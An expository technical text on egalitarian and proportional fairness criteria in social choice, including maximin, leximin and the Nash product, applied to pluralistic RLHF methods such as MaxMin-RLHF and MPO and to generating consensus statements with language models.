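Botan and colleagues compare two egalitarian properties. A rule has the maximin property if it chooses an outcome whose worst-off agent has as few disagreements as possible. It has the equity property if it minimizes the largest gap in disagreements between any two agents.

On the ten pairs, a model that chooses right on pairs 1, 3, 4 and 5 passes both tests, since every agent gets 6. But a model that chooses right on pairs 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 satisfies equity equally well, since every agent gets 4, even though all three agents want left on pairs 9 and 10.

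Botan and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both maximin and equity in every case. In their example, one outcome leaves two agents with one and three disagreements, and another leaves them with four each. Maximin requires the first outcome because its worst-off agent has fewer disagreements, and equity requires the second because both agents have the same number. A rule with either property must also sometimes overrule a consistent majority. Adding 50 agents who answer like A would change the majority model in the ten-pair example, but the maximin limit would stay at 6.

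A rule with both properties can still be manipulated. Suppose A falsely claims to want right on pairs 9–10, which were already being decided the way A wants. A and C now seem to disagree on all ten pairs, so each decision can match only one of them, and the best possible minimum is 5. For these answers, leximin selects right on pairs 1–2 and on just one of pairs 3–8. A's apparent agreement is 5, but its real agreement rises from 6 to 7, while C's falls from 6 to 5.

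Botan and colleagues prove that under any rule with the maximin property, an agent never gains from two cruder tactics, abstaining and reporting the exact opposite of its views. If A abstained, leximin would split pairs 3–8 evenly between B and C, and A would get 5. If A claimed to want right on every pair, it would get 4. Rules with the equity property do not protect against either tactic.

Under a maximin rule, an agent can't get an outcome it prefers by abstaining. Suppose it could. The rule rejects that outcome when the agent takes part, so that outcome must leave some other agent worse off than anyone is under the chosen one. That other agent is still there when the first abstains, so the rule would reject the outcome then too.

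A's lie worked only because A knew that B and C both wanted left on pairs 9–10. Agents who answer privately, about pairs they did not choose, will find it harder to tell which complaints are safe to make. But representatives of organised groups may know one another's views well and have a reason to exaggerate their disagreements.

### Maximin in language-model training

Developers commonly adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, while a penalty with strength β keeps it close to its starting point. The usual method pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed maximising the reward of the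 worst-off group instead.

They begin with an impossibility result. A pooled reward model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. If 80% of people choose response X nine times out of ten and the other 20% choose it one time out of ten, the pooled probability is 0.74, so the reward model favours X for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the distance between the pooled reward parameters and a group's own parameters is at least

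ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups, and D is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups of 80% and 20%, ε is the same for both, so the bound is four times as large for the minority. A further theorem shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the best one for the group.

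The result is about pooling. It does not rule out a single language model that serves both groups reasonably well, and their method produces one. It has two stages:

- The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each person to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle.
- In each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that group's reward, minus the usual penalty.

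In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the minority. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

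| Pair of tastes | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The gap between the first and last columns is large, but it overstates the method's benefit because the method's reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The fairer comparison is with pooling on equal groups, where the gains are between one and eight percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The clustering sorted all the simulated users correctly by the fourth round, but this was an easy task because each user had one of two scripted tastes, and real people's tastes are not so clearly divided.

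Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes to test what happens when the worst-off group is also small. The minority needed a share of about 20%, the same as in the original experiment, before it came near parity with the majority. Below that share, the minority's reward model had too little data, since its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so training maximised a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

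Their remedy is to learn a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and use each group's own comparisons only to learn its mix of those traits, so a small group's data have fewer numbers to determine. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The gain depends on the groups sharing traits, and if they share none, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) supports the diagnosis that averaging during reward learning is what disadvantages minorities, though it too used controlled data and fixed groups.

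### Finding the weights without retraining

MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute because reinforcement learning has to run again whenever the objective changes. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) combines existing language models, each trained for one preference.

They rewrite the maximin problem using weights λ_k that are non-negative and sum to 1. The lowest of several rewards equals their lowest possible weighted average, because all the weight can go on the lowest one. So

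max over policies of (min over k of reward k) = min over λ of (max over policies of the λ-weighted reward),

with the penalty included on both sides. A policy here is a language model's rule for choosing responses. Swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum is valid because a language model chooses its responses at random, with probabilities that can vary smoothly. Fixed answers to separate pairs cannot vary in this way. The penalty also removes ties like the one between A's model and the maximin model in the ten-pair example, so here the right weights do identify the right policy.

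For given weights, the best policy has a simple formula:

π(y) is proportional to π_1(y)^λ_1 × π_2(y)^λ_2 × … × π_K(y)^λ_K,

where π_k(y) is the probability of response y under the model trained for preference k. Suppose one model gives responses X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. Z becomes the most likely response, although neither model ranks it first, because multiplication punishes a response that either model finds improbable.

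To find the weights, Wang and colleagues start with equal ones, sample prompts and responses, estimate how the objective changes with each weight, and adjust the weights step by step. They normalise the rewards beforehand, so that a reward on a lower scale is not always the minimum.

The formula also helps in interpreting the impossibility result, because it shows that ordinary training on a single reward could produce the maximin policy if the reward weighted the groups by λ instead of by size.

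Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of agents. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which mixes the single-objective models in equal parts. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates against the original model.

| Method | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
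| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Model trained only for helpfulness | 39.1% | 47.6% |

MPO has the highest minimum in both columns, but with the weak penalty, training with MPO, Reward Soups or MaxMin-RLHF made the model less helpful than it was before. With the strong penalty, MaxMin-RLHF's minimum score, which it was meant to maximise, was slightly lower than that of the model trained only for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on three imperfect reward models evidently does not always find the maximin policy.

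With the weak penalty, the weight on humour fell to about zero because the model trained for harmlessness was already funny enough. Similarly, B has zero weight in the ten-pair example because a compromise between A and C already serves it well. Such an agent doesn't affect the result until its satisfaction becomes the lowest.

MPO has to keep all the single-preference models in memory, and adding a preference means finding the weights again. It also assumes that someone has already sorted the people into groups.

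### Searching for a consensus statement

Maximin can also guide the wording of a single text. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each agent by a language model prompted with that agent's opinion. They use a statement's probability under this model as a measure of how well it suits the agent. In their toy example, one agent favours solar power and the other nuclear. The table gives the probability of each of the four possible statements under the two agents' models.

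| What the statement recommends | Solar agent | Nuclear agent | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy from a mix of sources | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| Clean energy with solar power first | 49% | 14% | 14% |
| Nuclear power | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Waiting | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Maximin selects the mix of sources. In practice, there are far too many possible statements to list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and even with only two options per token, it could write about a thousand trillion different 50-token statements.

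Choosing the best token at each step tends to produce vague text, because a noncommittal word is often the least objectionable. Blair and Larson therefore tried two methods that look further ahead. Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to four tokens long, takes the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step and extends them all. Both can keep a contentious phrase if a qualification soon after makes up for it.

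They scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off agent, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the agent's model seems to be choosing among at each step. They also tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism and voting.

| Method | Average worst-agent perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
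| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with the same model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

Search clearly improves the quantity it optimises. It is less certain that people would prefer the resulting statements, because the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, guided the search and scored the results. The original Habermas Machine used a different language model, which may explain part of its poor score. In a separate test with 42 people who had each rated five statements on abortion, the Llama model's probabilities correlated fairly weakly with the ratings, though the correlation rose when the model was given more of a person's written opinion. Blair and Larson have no guarantee for the single statement, and they recommend using the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

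### When one agent sets the limit

Suppose that 99 agents answer like A and one answers like C. A's model gives each of the 99 agents 10 agreements and C only 2. The maximin model gives every agent 6, so the 99 agents lose 396 agreements in total and C gains 4.

That may be defensible if C's views are real, but it is harder to defend if C's learned preference model is wrong. In the original example with three agents, suppose that C actually wants left on every pair, as A does, but its learned model has pairs 1–8 reversed. A's model would give the three agents true scores of (10, 8, 10). Leximin, relying on the learned model, selects right on pairs 1–4, which gives them true scores of (6, 8, 6). A and C each lose four pairs, and B gains nothing.

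This kind of error is a real possibility because taking the minimum selects whichever agent looks worst off, and agents with noisy data often look worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences clearly single out the fewest responses. Careless answers like the hurried volunteer's can produce the same pattern.

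One reply is to soften the criterion. Bourdache and Perny study generalised Gini functions, which sort the agents from worst off to best off and attach a weight to each position:

value = α_1 × lowest satisfaction + α_2 × second-lowest + … + α_n × highest,

with α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_n ≥ 0. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and a positive weight on the lowest position alone gives maximin. In one of their examples, the utilitarian choice gives three agents (70, 61, 37) and the maximin choice gives them (55, 49, 48). Weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 select a third option worth (71, 50, 45), which has almost the same total as the utilitarian choice but leaves the worst-off agent with 45 instead of 37.

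The weights determine how much the better-off agents should lose to help the worst-off one. Moving from the majority model towards right on pairs 1–4 gives C one more pair for every pair that A and B each lose. This is worth doing only if α_1 is larger than α_2 + α_3. Someone has to choose the weights, and Bourdache and Perny propose to infer them by asking a decision-maker to compare outcomes. For example, a preference for (6, 8, 6) over (8, 10, 4) shows that α_1 is larger than α_2 + α_3.

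Power means offer another scale between the average and the minimum. For n agents with satisfactions s_1 to s_n, the power mean is

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean equals the average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. On the ten pairs, the average and the geometric mean both select the majority model. The harmonic mean selects the model "right on pairs 1–3", with agreements of (7, 9, 5), a compromise that neither the average nor maximin selects.

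Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use this family in *MINT* to describe ways of choosing training examples for a language model that has to meet several objectives. In their experiments, they use the minimum. For each turn of a conversation, they sample eight replies, score each for practical help and for warmth, and train the model to prefer the reply with the highest minimum score to the one with the lowest. Ties go to the reply with the higher sum. The average score on the weaker quality rose from 0.37 to 0.64 in emotional-support conversations and from 0.58 to 0.66 in price negotiations. The improvement was larger where the original model's two scores were further apart. These figures compare the trained model with the original, so they do not show that the minimum works better than a softer mean. The same judge model chose the examples and graded the results.

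*Projection Optimization* (2025) generalises the choice further by letting each group have its own p and target. Its consensus goal is to bring the rewards as close as possible to a point that meets every group's target.

People who choose for others seem to mix these criteria too. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to pick one drink for two guests. In one example, the four drinks were worth (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (2, 12) to the guests. The second drink is best under maximin, and the third has the largest sum. The first has the smallest gap between the guests, although both would prefer the second. Maximin described the participants' choices best, but the sum and a dislike of inequality also explained some of them. When participants were told they were players themselves, their choices moved towards the sum.

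Softer criteria limit how much the others can lose for the sake of one agent, but they also make the result depend again on how many agents favour each model. With 99 agents like A and one like C, the harmonic mean selects A's model and leaves C with 2 out of 10. A generalised Gini function would give C more only if the weight on the worst-off position exceeded the other 99 weights combined.

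## Testing the result against the proportional share

An agent that decided alone would take the whole cake. Where the agents must share a preference model, it would pick the model in the class that serves it best. Its proportional share is one n-th of the satisfaction it would get from that model. A model f is proportional if it gives every agent at least its share:

s_i(f) ≥ (1/n) × (max over g in F of s_i(g)), for every agent i.

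Dividing both sides by the maximum gives a simpler condition: every agent's normalised satisfaction must be at least 1/n.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) extends fair division from divided goods to shared decisions. In its model, a group settles several issues at once by picking one alternative for each, and an agent's utilities from the issues add up. In the paper's example, Alice likes Italian food, Bob likes Indian food, and they have to eat together. Envy-freeness, a common test for divided goods, requires that nobody would rather have another person's part. It makes little sense here, because Alice would still be eating the same meal if she swapped seats with Bob. The proportional share still makes sense. If they also see a film, Bob may accept Italian food in return for choosing the film, so that each decides one of the two issues.

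In the ten-pair example, the proportional share is a third of the ten pairs, or about 3.3. A's model fails because it gives C only 2. The majority model passes with 4, and the maximin models pass with 6.

An agent's proportional share depends on both the number of agents and the model class. If the best model in the class for an agent matches 60% of that agent's comparisons, the agent's share among three agents is 20%, not 33%.

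### The maximin model passes if any model does

Let r_i(f) be the normalised satisfaction of agent i under model f, and let f* be the model that maximin selects on this measure.

1. If some model g in the class is proportional, its lowest normalised satisfaction is at least 1/n.
2. No model in the class has a higher minimum than f*, so the lowest r_i(f*) is at least as high as the lowest r_i(g).
3. The lowest r_i(f*) is therefore at least 1/n, which makes f* proportional.

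The argument holds for neural networks as well as for ten pairs, because it assumes only that a maximin model exists. It also holds for any fraction of the share. *The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023) proves that if some outcome gives every agent a fraction α of its share, then the outcome chosen by leximin on utilities divided by the shares does too. Dividing by the share instead of by the best attainable satisfaction multiplies every agent's figure by n, so both methods select the same models.

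If the maximin model f* fails the test, no model in the class is proportional, so f* is useful even to someone who would rather use another model. A solver can stop its search early if it finds a model whose minimum is at least 1/n, or if its upper bound on the highest achievable minimum falls below 1/n. Local search and neural network training can show that a proportional model exists but not that none does, since a better model may exist when the one they found fails.

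*Approximate Solutions To Max-Min Fair and Proportionally Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Rothe) cites a proof that deciding whether a proportional allocation of indivisible goods exists is NP-complete, even for two agents with identical values. Kahana and Hazon conclude that computing leximin on the normalised utilities must also be intractable, since its outcome would show whether such an allocation exists.

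The lemma fails for raw satisfaction. In the earlier example with best utilities of 10 and 1, outcome two gives each agent half of its best and is proportional, but raw maximin selects outcome one, which gives agent 1 only 40%. Fractions of comparisons can have the same problem when the model class fits some agents better than others. If two agents' best attainable results are 100% and 60%, their proportional shares are 50% and 30%. A model that satisfies them to 52% and 35% is proportional, but raw maximin ranks it below a model that gives both 45%, which is less than the first agent's 50% share. If the class contains a perfect model for each agent, every agent's best result is 100% and the two versions of maximin give the same result.

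The lemma can also fail if we divide by something other than the proportional share. In an example from Kahana and Hazon, two agents choose among three options in each of two rounds. They agree on the best option in the second round, which is worth 1 to each. The table gives their totals for each choice in the first round.

| Choice in round one | Agent 1 (share 16.5) | Agent 2 (share 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
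| First option | 33 | 3 |
| Second option | 17 | 5 |
| Third option | 9 | 9 |

Only the second option is proportional. Leximin on raw totals picks the third. Leximin on totals divided by the round-robin share, a weaker benchmark explained below, also picks the third, because that share is 1 for both agents here.

### When a proportional model exists

Two agents opposed on a single comparison have no proportional model, because one of them gets nothing.

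More comparisons allow more compromise. When two agents have answered the same m equally important comparisons, and a model can decide each one separately, it can divide the comparisons they disagree on as evenly as possible between them. A proportional model then exists unless m is odd and the agents disagree on every comparison. If the number of disagreements is odd, one agent gets half a comparison less than an even split would give, but agreeing on even one comparison makes up for that.

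For more agents, a probabilistic argument works without any knowledge of their answers. Decide each comparison by tossing a fair coin. Whatever an agent prefers, each toss matches its answer with probability 1/2, so its satisfaction is the average of m independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean, gives

P(s_i ≤ 1/2 − t) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

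The probability that at least one of n agents falls this low is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, n × exp(−2mt²). If that number is below 1, there is a positive probability that every agent ends up above 1/2 − t. So at least one possible set of decisions puts every agent above 1/2 − t, and the maximin model does at least as well for the worst-off agent.

We can set t = 1/2 − 1/n to guarantee every agent more than 1/n. For three agents, t is 1/6 and the condition becomes 3 × exp(−m/18) < 1, which holds for m ≥ 20.

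| Agents | Proportional share | Comparisons per agent that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 20 |
| 4 | 25% | 12 |
| 5 | 20% | 9 |
| 10 | 10% | 8 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 |

The numbers barely grow as agents join because the share shrinks and each new agent adds only one small probability to the sum.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. With three agents and two comparisons, the share is two thirds of a comparison, so each agent needs one match. A model gives an agent no match only if it decides both comparisons against that agent. Each agent therefore rules out one of the four possible models, and three agents rule out at most three, so at least one model is proportional. With four comparisons, each agent needs two matches and rules out five of sixteen models, which again leaves at least one. With too few comparisons, a proportional model may not exist. If eight agents hold all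 eight possible combinations of opinions on three comparisons, every model disagrees with one of them on all three and so gives that agent less than the proportional share.

For the 19 food-rescue stakeholders with 45 comparisons each, the argument shows that some set of decisions would match every stakeholder on at least 15 comparisons, however much they disagreed. The proportional share is fewer than 3 comparisons. But the argument assumes that a model can decide each comparison separately, which a linear scoring rule with seven weights cannot do.

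Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, give a small example of how such restrictions can rule out a fair outcome. Two voters want opposite decisions on each of two issues. Giving each voter one issue would be fair, but a constraint allows only the two outcomes in which one voter wins both. In food rescue, a model class that uses only distance has the same effect, because it contains one model that always prefers the nearer pantry and one that always prefers the farther pantry. If two agents disagree about distance, either model decides every comparison in favor of the same agent, so a thousand comparisons allow no more compromise than one.

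Unequal stakes can also remove the room for compromise. For example, three agents might answer 20 comparisons, one with a stake of 81 and 19 with a stake of 1 each. If two of the agents disagree on the large comparison, the loser gets only 19 out of 100 even if it wins all the others, well below its proportional share of a third. In the coin-toss argument, when the weights w_j sum to 1, the bound for each agent becomes exp(−2t² / Σ w_j²), so 1/Σ w_j² takes the place of m. That quantity is about 1.5 in this example, so the 20 comparisons offer hardly more room for compromise than one or two comparisons with equal stakes.

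### Passing the test with a result worse than chance

Tossing a coin for each pair matches every agent half the time on average, however many agents there are, while the proportional share is lower than half for three or more agents. The majority model in the ten-pair example therefore passes, although C would expect more matches from coin tosses. With 19 agents and 45 comparisons, a model can decide 42 comparisons against one agent and still pass.

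The proportional share is a stronger guarantee in cake-cutting than it is for a shared model. Bogomolnaia and Moulin explain that nobody can guarantee every agent more than 1/n of the cake's value, because agents with identical tastes cannot all receive pieces worth more than that. For a shared model, the limit comes from agents with opposed preferences, and just two of them can limit each other to one half.

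How a random choice compares with the proportional share also depends on the number of alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues show that dividing goods is a special case of their problem, in which each good is an issue with n alternatives, one for each agent who might receive it. Choosing among them at random gives each agent a value of 1/n of the whole on average, the same as the proportional share. A comparison has only two alternatives, so the random benchmark stays at one half while the proportional share falls as n grows.

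For some model classes, the test can be impossible to fail. Suppose the best linear scoring rule matches a fraction b of an agent's comparisons. The worst rule is its reverse, which matches 1 − b, ignoring ties. With n agents, the agent's share is b/n, so the worst rule gives the agent its share whenever b is at most n/(n + 1). This threshold is 75% with three agents and 95% with 19. The test therefore protects an agent least when the model class fits that agent badly.

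One could instead require that every agent be matched at least half the time. The lemma still applies, because its argument holds for any set of benchmarks as long as maximin is applied to each agent's satisfaction divided by their benchmark. The benchmarks here are all equal, so maximin on raw satisfaction meets the requirement if any model can. It does so in the ten-pair example, where the worst-off agents have a satisfaction of 6. But this requirement is harder to meet than the proportional share. The coin-toss argument guarantees only a little less than one half, and two agents who disagree on an odd number of equal comparisons cannot both reach half.

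A still stricter test would require each agent to get at least 1/n of the largest improvement over a coin toss that it could get. With three agents that each have a perfect model in the class, the consensus model would then have to match two thirds of each agent's comparisons. A and C in the ten-pair example cannot both reach that share, because they get at most 12 matches between them. No model can pass a test that requires matching more than half of each agent's comparisons if two agents disagree on every pair.

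### Tests for cases where no model is proportional

An obvious fix is to measure how close a model comes to being proportional. A model is α-proportional if every agent gets at least α times its share. Nguyen and colleagues study the largest α that any allocation can reach. For a shared model, this is n times the maximin value of normalised satisfaction, which is 1.8 in the ten-pair example and 0 for two agents opposed on one comparison. When allocating goods among a fixed number of agents, they can find an allocation within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time. Their method keeps a small set of allocations that includes, for every possible allocation, one that is nearly as good for every agent. This approximates keeping every attainable combination of satisfactions.

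The largest α can be zero even if the group behaves as fairly as it can, so Conitzer and colleagues propose tests that allow for unavoidable losses. A set of decisions is proportional up to one decision if every agent below its proportional share would reach it if some single decision were changed in that agent's favour. When two agents disagree on a single comparison, either choice passes this test.

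This concession is minor when there are many equal comparisons, but large when they are few or unequal. Suppose two agents disagree on two comparisons and one agent wins both. The loser has nothing but would reach its share of 1 by winning either comparison, so the result passes even though a proportional one was available. In the example with the stake of 81, an agent could lose all 20 comparisons and the result would still pass, because the big comparison alone is worth more than the agent's share.

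The round-robin share uses a procedure as its benchmark. The agents take turns, and at each turn an agent picks any open comparison and decides it. An agent who comes last can count on getting at least its n-th most important comparison, then at least its 2n-th, and so on. Adding these stakes gives the round-robin share:

RRS_i = v(n) + v(2n) + v(3n) + …,

where v(k) is the stake of agent i's k-th most important comparison and the sum ends at the last multiple of n. For three agents, one of whom has stakes of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, that agent's round-robin share is 7 + 4 = 11. Its proportional share is 13. A still weaker version, the pessimistic proportional share, lets the agent decide the same number of comparisons but only the least important ones, worth 5 + 4 = 9.

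If the comparisons can be awarded separately to different agents, taking turns gives every agent its round-robin share, so this test can always be passed. The result in the example above, where one agent lost both comparisons, fails the test because that agent's round-robin share is 1. The round-robin share also leaves out an agent's highest stakes, so in the example with the stake of 81 it is only 6 out of 100.

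An agent who gets its round-robin share also gets at least half its proportional share if it may change one decision. If its stakes are sorted from largest to smallest and split into blocks of n, the last stake in each block is at least the average of the next block, so the round-robin share is at least 1/n of everything after the first block. The top stake is at least 1/n of the first block. The round-robin share and the top stake therefore add up to at least the proportional share, so the larger of them is at least half of it. An agent who has its round-robin share and wins its top comparison gets at least that larger amount.

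### What leximin and the product of utilities achieve

Conitzer and colleagues use the lemma's argument to prove that leximin always meets the round-robin test too. They divide each agent's utility by its round-robin share. Taking turns then gives everyone at least 1, so leximin must also give everyone at least 1. Taking turns can leave every agent worse off than necessary, which leximin avoids. In their example, two agents face two issues, and each agent has a favourite alternative on a different issue that is worth 1 to it and nothing to the other agent. The other alternative on each issue is worth 2/3 to both. Agents who take turns may each pick their favourite and get 1, although both would get 4/3 from the two compromises.

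The Nash criterion, which picks the outcome with the highest product of utilities, needs no normalisation. As Endriss notes, multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant does not change how the product ranks outcomes. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the product is proportional up to one decision. Their argument, simplified to the case where everyone gets something, is by contradiction. Scale the utilities so that agent i's share is 1 and every other agent currently gets 1. If agent i has u < 1, winning every decision would gain it n − u, which is more than the n − 1 that all the others have together. On some decision, then, agent i would gain more than the others could lose. Call the others' possible loss δ. Switching that decision reduces the product of the others' utilities to no less than 1 − δ and raises agent i's utility above u + δ. If agent i is still short of 1 after the switch,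 the product has gone up, because

(1 − δ)(u + δ) = u + δ(1 − u − δ) ≥ u,

and agent i in fact gets more than u + δ. The original outcome therefore did not have the highest product.

The table combines these results with those of Kahana and Hazon. "As proportional as possible" means the rule reaches the highest α available, and a fraction means the rule guarantees that fraction of the benchmark.

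| Rule | As proportional as possible | Round-robin share | Proportional up to one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, divided by proportional share, two agents | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Leximin, divided by proportional share, three or more agents | Yes | No fixed fraction | No fixed fraction |
| Leximin, divided by round-robin share | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Highest product | No | 1/n | Yes |
| Taking turns | No | Yes | Yes |

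Kahana and Hazon prove that the conflict in the second row is unavoidable. With three or more agents, no rule that is always as proportional as possible can guarantee any fixed fraction of the other two benchmarks. The following case, based on the idea of their proof, shows why. It has one big comparison and twelve small ones.

- Agent 1 cares only about the big comparison, with a stake of 188.
- Agent 2 wants the opposite decision on the big comparison, also with a stake of 188, and has a stake of 1 in each small one.
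- Agent 3 has a stake of 1 in each small comparison and always disagrees with agent 2.

Agent 1 gets nothing unless it wins the big comparison. If it does, agent 2 can get at most 12 out of 200. Because this is so far below agent 2's best result, leximin on normalised satisfaction gives it 11 of the small comparisons and leaves agent 3 with one. Agent 3's proportional and round-robin shares are both 4, so it falls short of both and would still do so with one more comparison. If there are more small comparisons and the big one is worth more, agent 3's shortfall can become arbitrarily severe. Leximin on utilities divided by the round-robin share would give agents 2 and 3 six small comparisons each.

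The first rule makes agent 3 share a loss it had no part in, while the second makes agent 2 bear that loss alone. The even split seems easier to defend here, which is a reason not to let "as proportional as possible" decide the choice when no proportional model exists. When one does exist, the conflict disappears because a proportional outcome also meets the other two tests.

Maximising the product has the opposite weakness. It can rule out a proportional outcome when another outcome benefits many agents. In one of Kahana and Hazon's examples, four agents rank six options in each of six rounds, and an option earns 5 points from an agent who ranks it first, 4 for second place and so on down to 0. Three agents have identical rankings and the fourth ranks the options almost in reverse. Each agent's proportional share is 7.5 points. The outcome with the highest product gives the three agents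 30 points each and the fourth only 6. Switching one round to the fourth agent's favourite would give it 10 points and the others 25 each, which is proportional, but the product would fall from 162,000 to 156,250. Leximin gives the fourth agent 16 points and the others 17 each, all well above the proportional share, but the three who agree get little more than the one who disagrees with them. Whether that is fair depends on how much a group's size should count.

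### Equal comparisons and decisions that arrive one at a time

Most of these conflicts come from unequal stakes. Kahana and Hazon therefore also study the case where every agent ranks the options and the points depend only on rank, as in the last example. With two options per round, the preferred one earns 1 point and the other 0, so each round is an equally weighted comparison. In this setting, leximin is as proportional as possible, gives every agent its round-robin share, and is proportional up to one decision. Conitzer and colleagues had left open whether any rule could combine the last two properties without passing up changes that help some agents and hurt none. Leximin never passes up such changes, so the answer is yes for this case.

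Leximin also leaves every agent less than one point short of its share. The proof counts options, as it did for two comparisons. In a round with k options, k − 1 points can be divided among the agents in any whole numbers. An agent due x points rules out only the x options it ranks lowest. Together the agents rule out at most k − 1 options, so at least one option gives every agent the points it is due. Over T rounds, this allows every agent to get its share rounded down to a whole number, which is T/n rounded down for T equal comparisons. No rule can guarantee a smaller gap for every n, because in a single round with n options, each of the n agents may rank a different option last. Whichever option wins, one agent gets 0 points, and its share is (n − 1)/n.

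So far, all the comparisons have been available in advance, as when someone chooses a consensus model from recorded examples. But a group that votes on each decision as it comes up cannot see the later ones. Kahana and Hazon prove that with unrestricted stakes, no rule for such a group can guarantee either proportionality up to one decision or any fixed fraction of the round-robin share.

For the full round-robin share, three rounds between two opposed agents show this. The first round is worth 1 to both. Suppose agent 1 wins it; the other case is symmetric. The second round is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2. If agent 1 wins again and the third round is worthless, agent 2 ends with nothing, although its round-robin share is 1/2. So agent 2 must win the second round. Now suppose the third round is worth 4 to both, which raises the round-robin shares to 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent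 2. Whoever loses this round falls short of its share, since agent 2 would have only 1/2 and agent 1 only 1.

When points depend only on rank, a simple rule avoids this problem. In each round it picks the option that gives the best running totals by the leximin criterion. Every agent still ends up less than one point short of its share, and the rule gives every agent its round-robin share and is proportional up to one decision. But no rule that decides round by round, including this one, can always find a proportional outcome when one exists. Suppose agents 1 and 2 oppose agents 3 and 4 in the first round. If agent 1 then opposes the other three in the second, everyone can win at least once only if agents 1 and 2 won the first round. If agent 4 opposes the other three instead, agents 3 and 4 must have won it. A rule that has to settle the first round before the second is known will be wrong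 in one of these cases.

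## Checking whether groups get influence in line with their size

The proportional share sets a minimum for each agent separately, and in a large population that minimum is tiny. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 agents share one view and the other 200 share another. Each agent's proportional share is a thousandth of its best attainable satisfaction. A model that matches the view of the 800 whenever the two groups disagree still passes the test if they agree on even 1% of the comparisons.

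Group proportionality requires a group's influence to match its share of the agents, so the 200 agents should prevail in about a fifth of their disputes with the other 800. Maximin does not aim at this. Adding any number of copies of an existing agent leaves the minimum satisfaction under every model unchanged, because each copy has the same satisfaction as the original. The copies can, however, change how leximin breaks ties.

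*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies this conflict for groups that divide time or probability among several outcomes. Each agent either likes or dislikes each outcome. For example, suppose nine members of a club can meet only on Mondays and a tenth only on Thursdays. Under leximin, half the meetings are held on each day, as they would be if the club had only one Monday member. This satisfies what the paper calls individual fair share, because every member can attend at least a tenth of the meetings. The paper's unanimous fair share also requires that any k of the n agents with identical preferences like the outcome at least k/n of the time, which would put nine-tenths of the meetings on Mondays.

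### A group of 80% and a group of 20%

The same conflict arises when the agents must share one linear scoring rule. With two attributes, an agent's weights form an arrow in the plane. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling both weights doesn't change any decision. Subtracting the second option's attributes from the first's gives another arrow, and the rule scores the first option higher if the two arrows are less than 90° apart.

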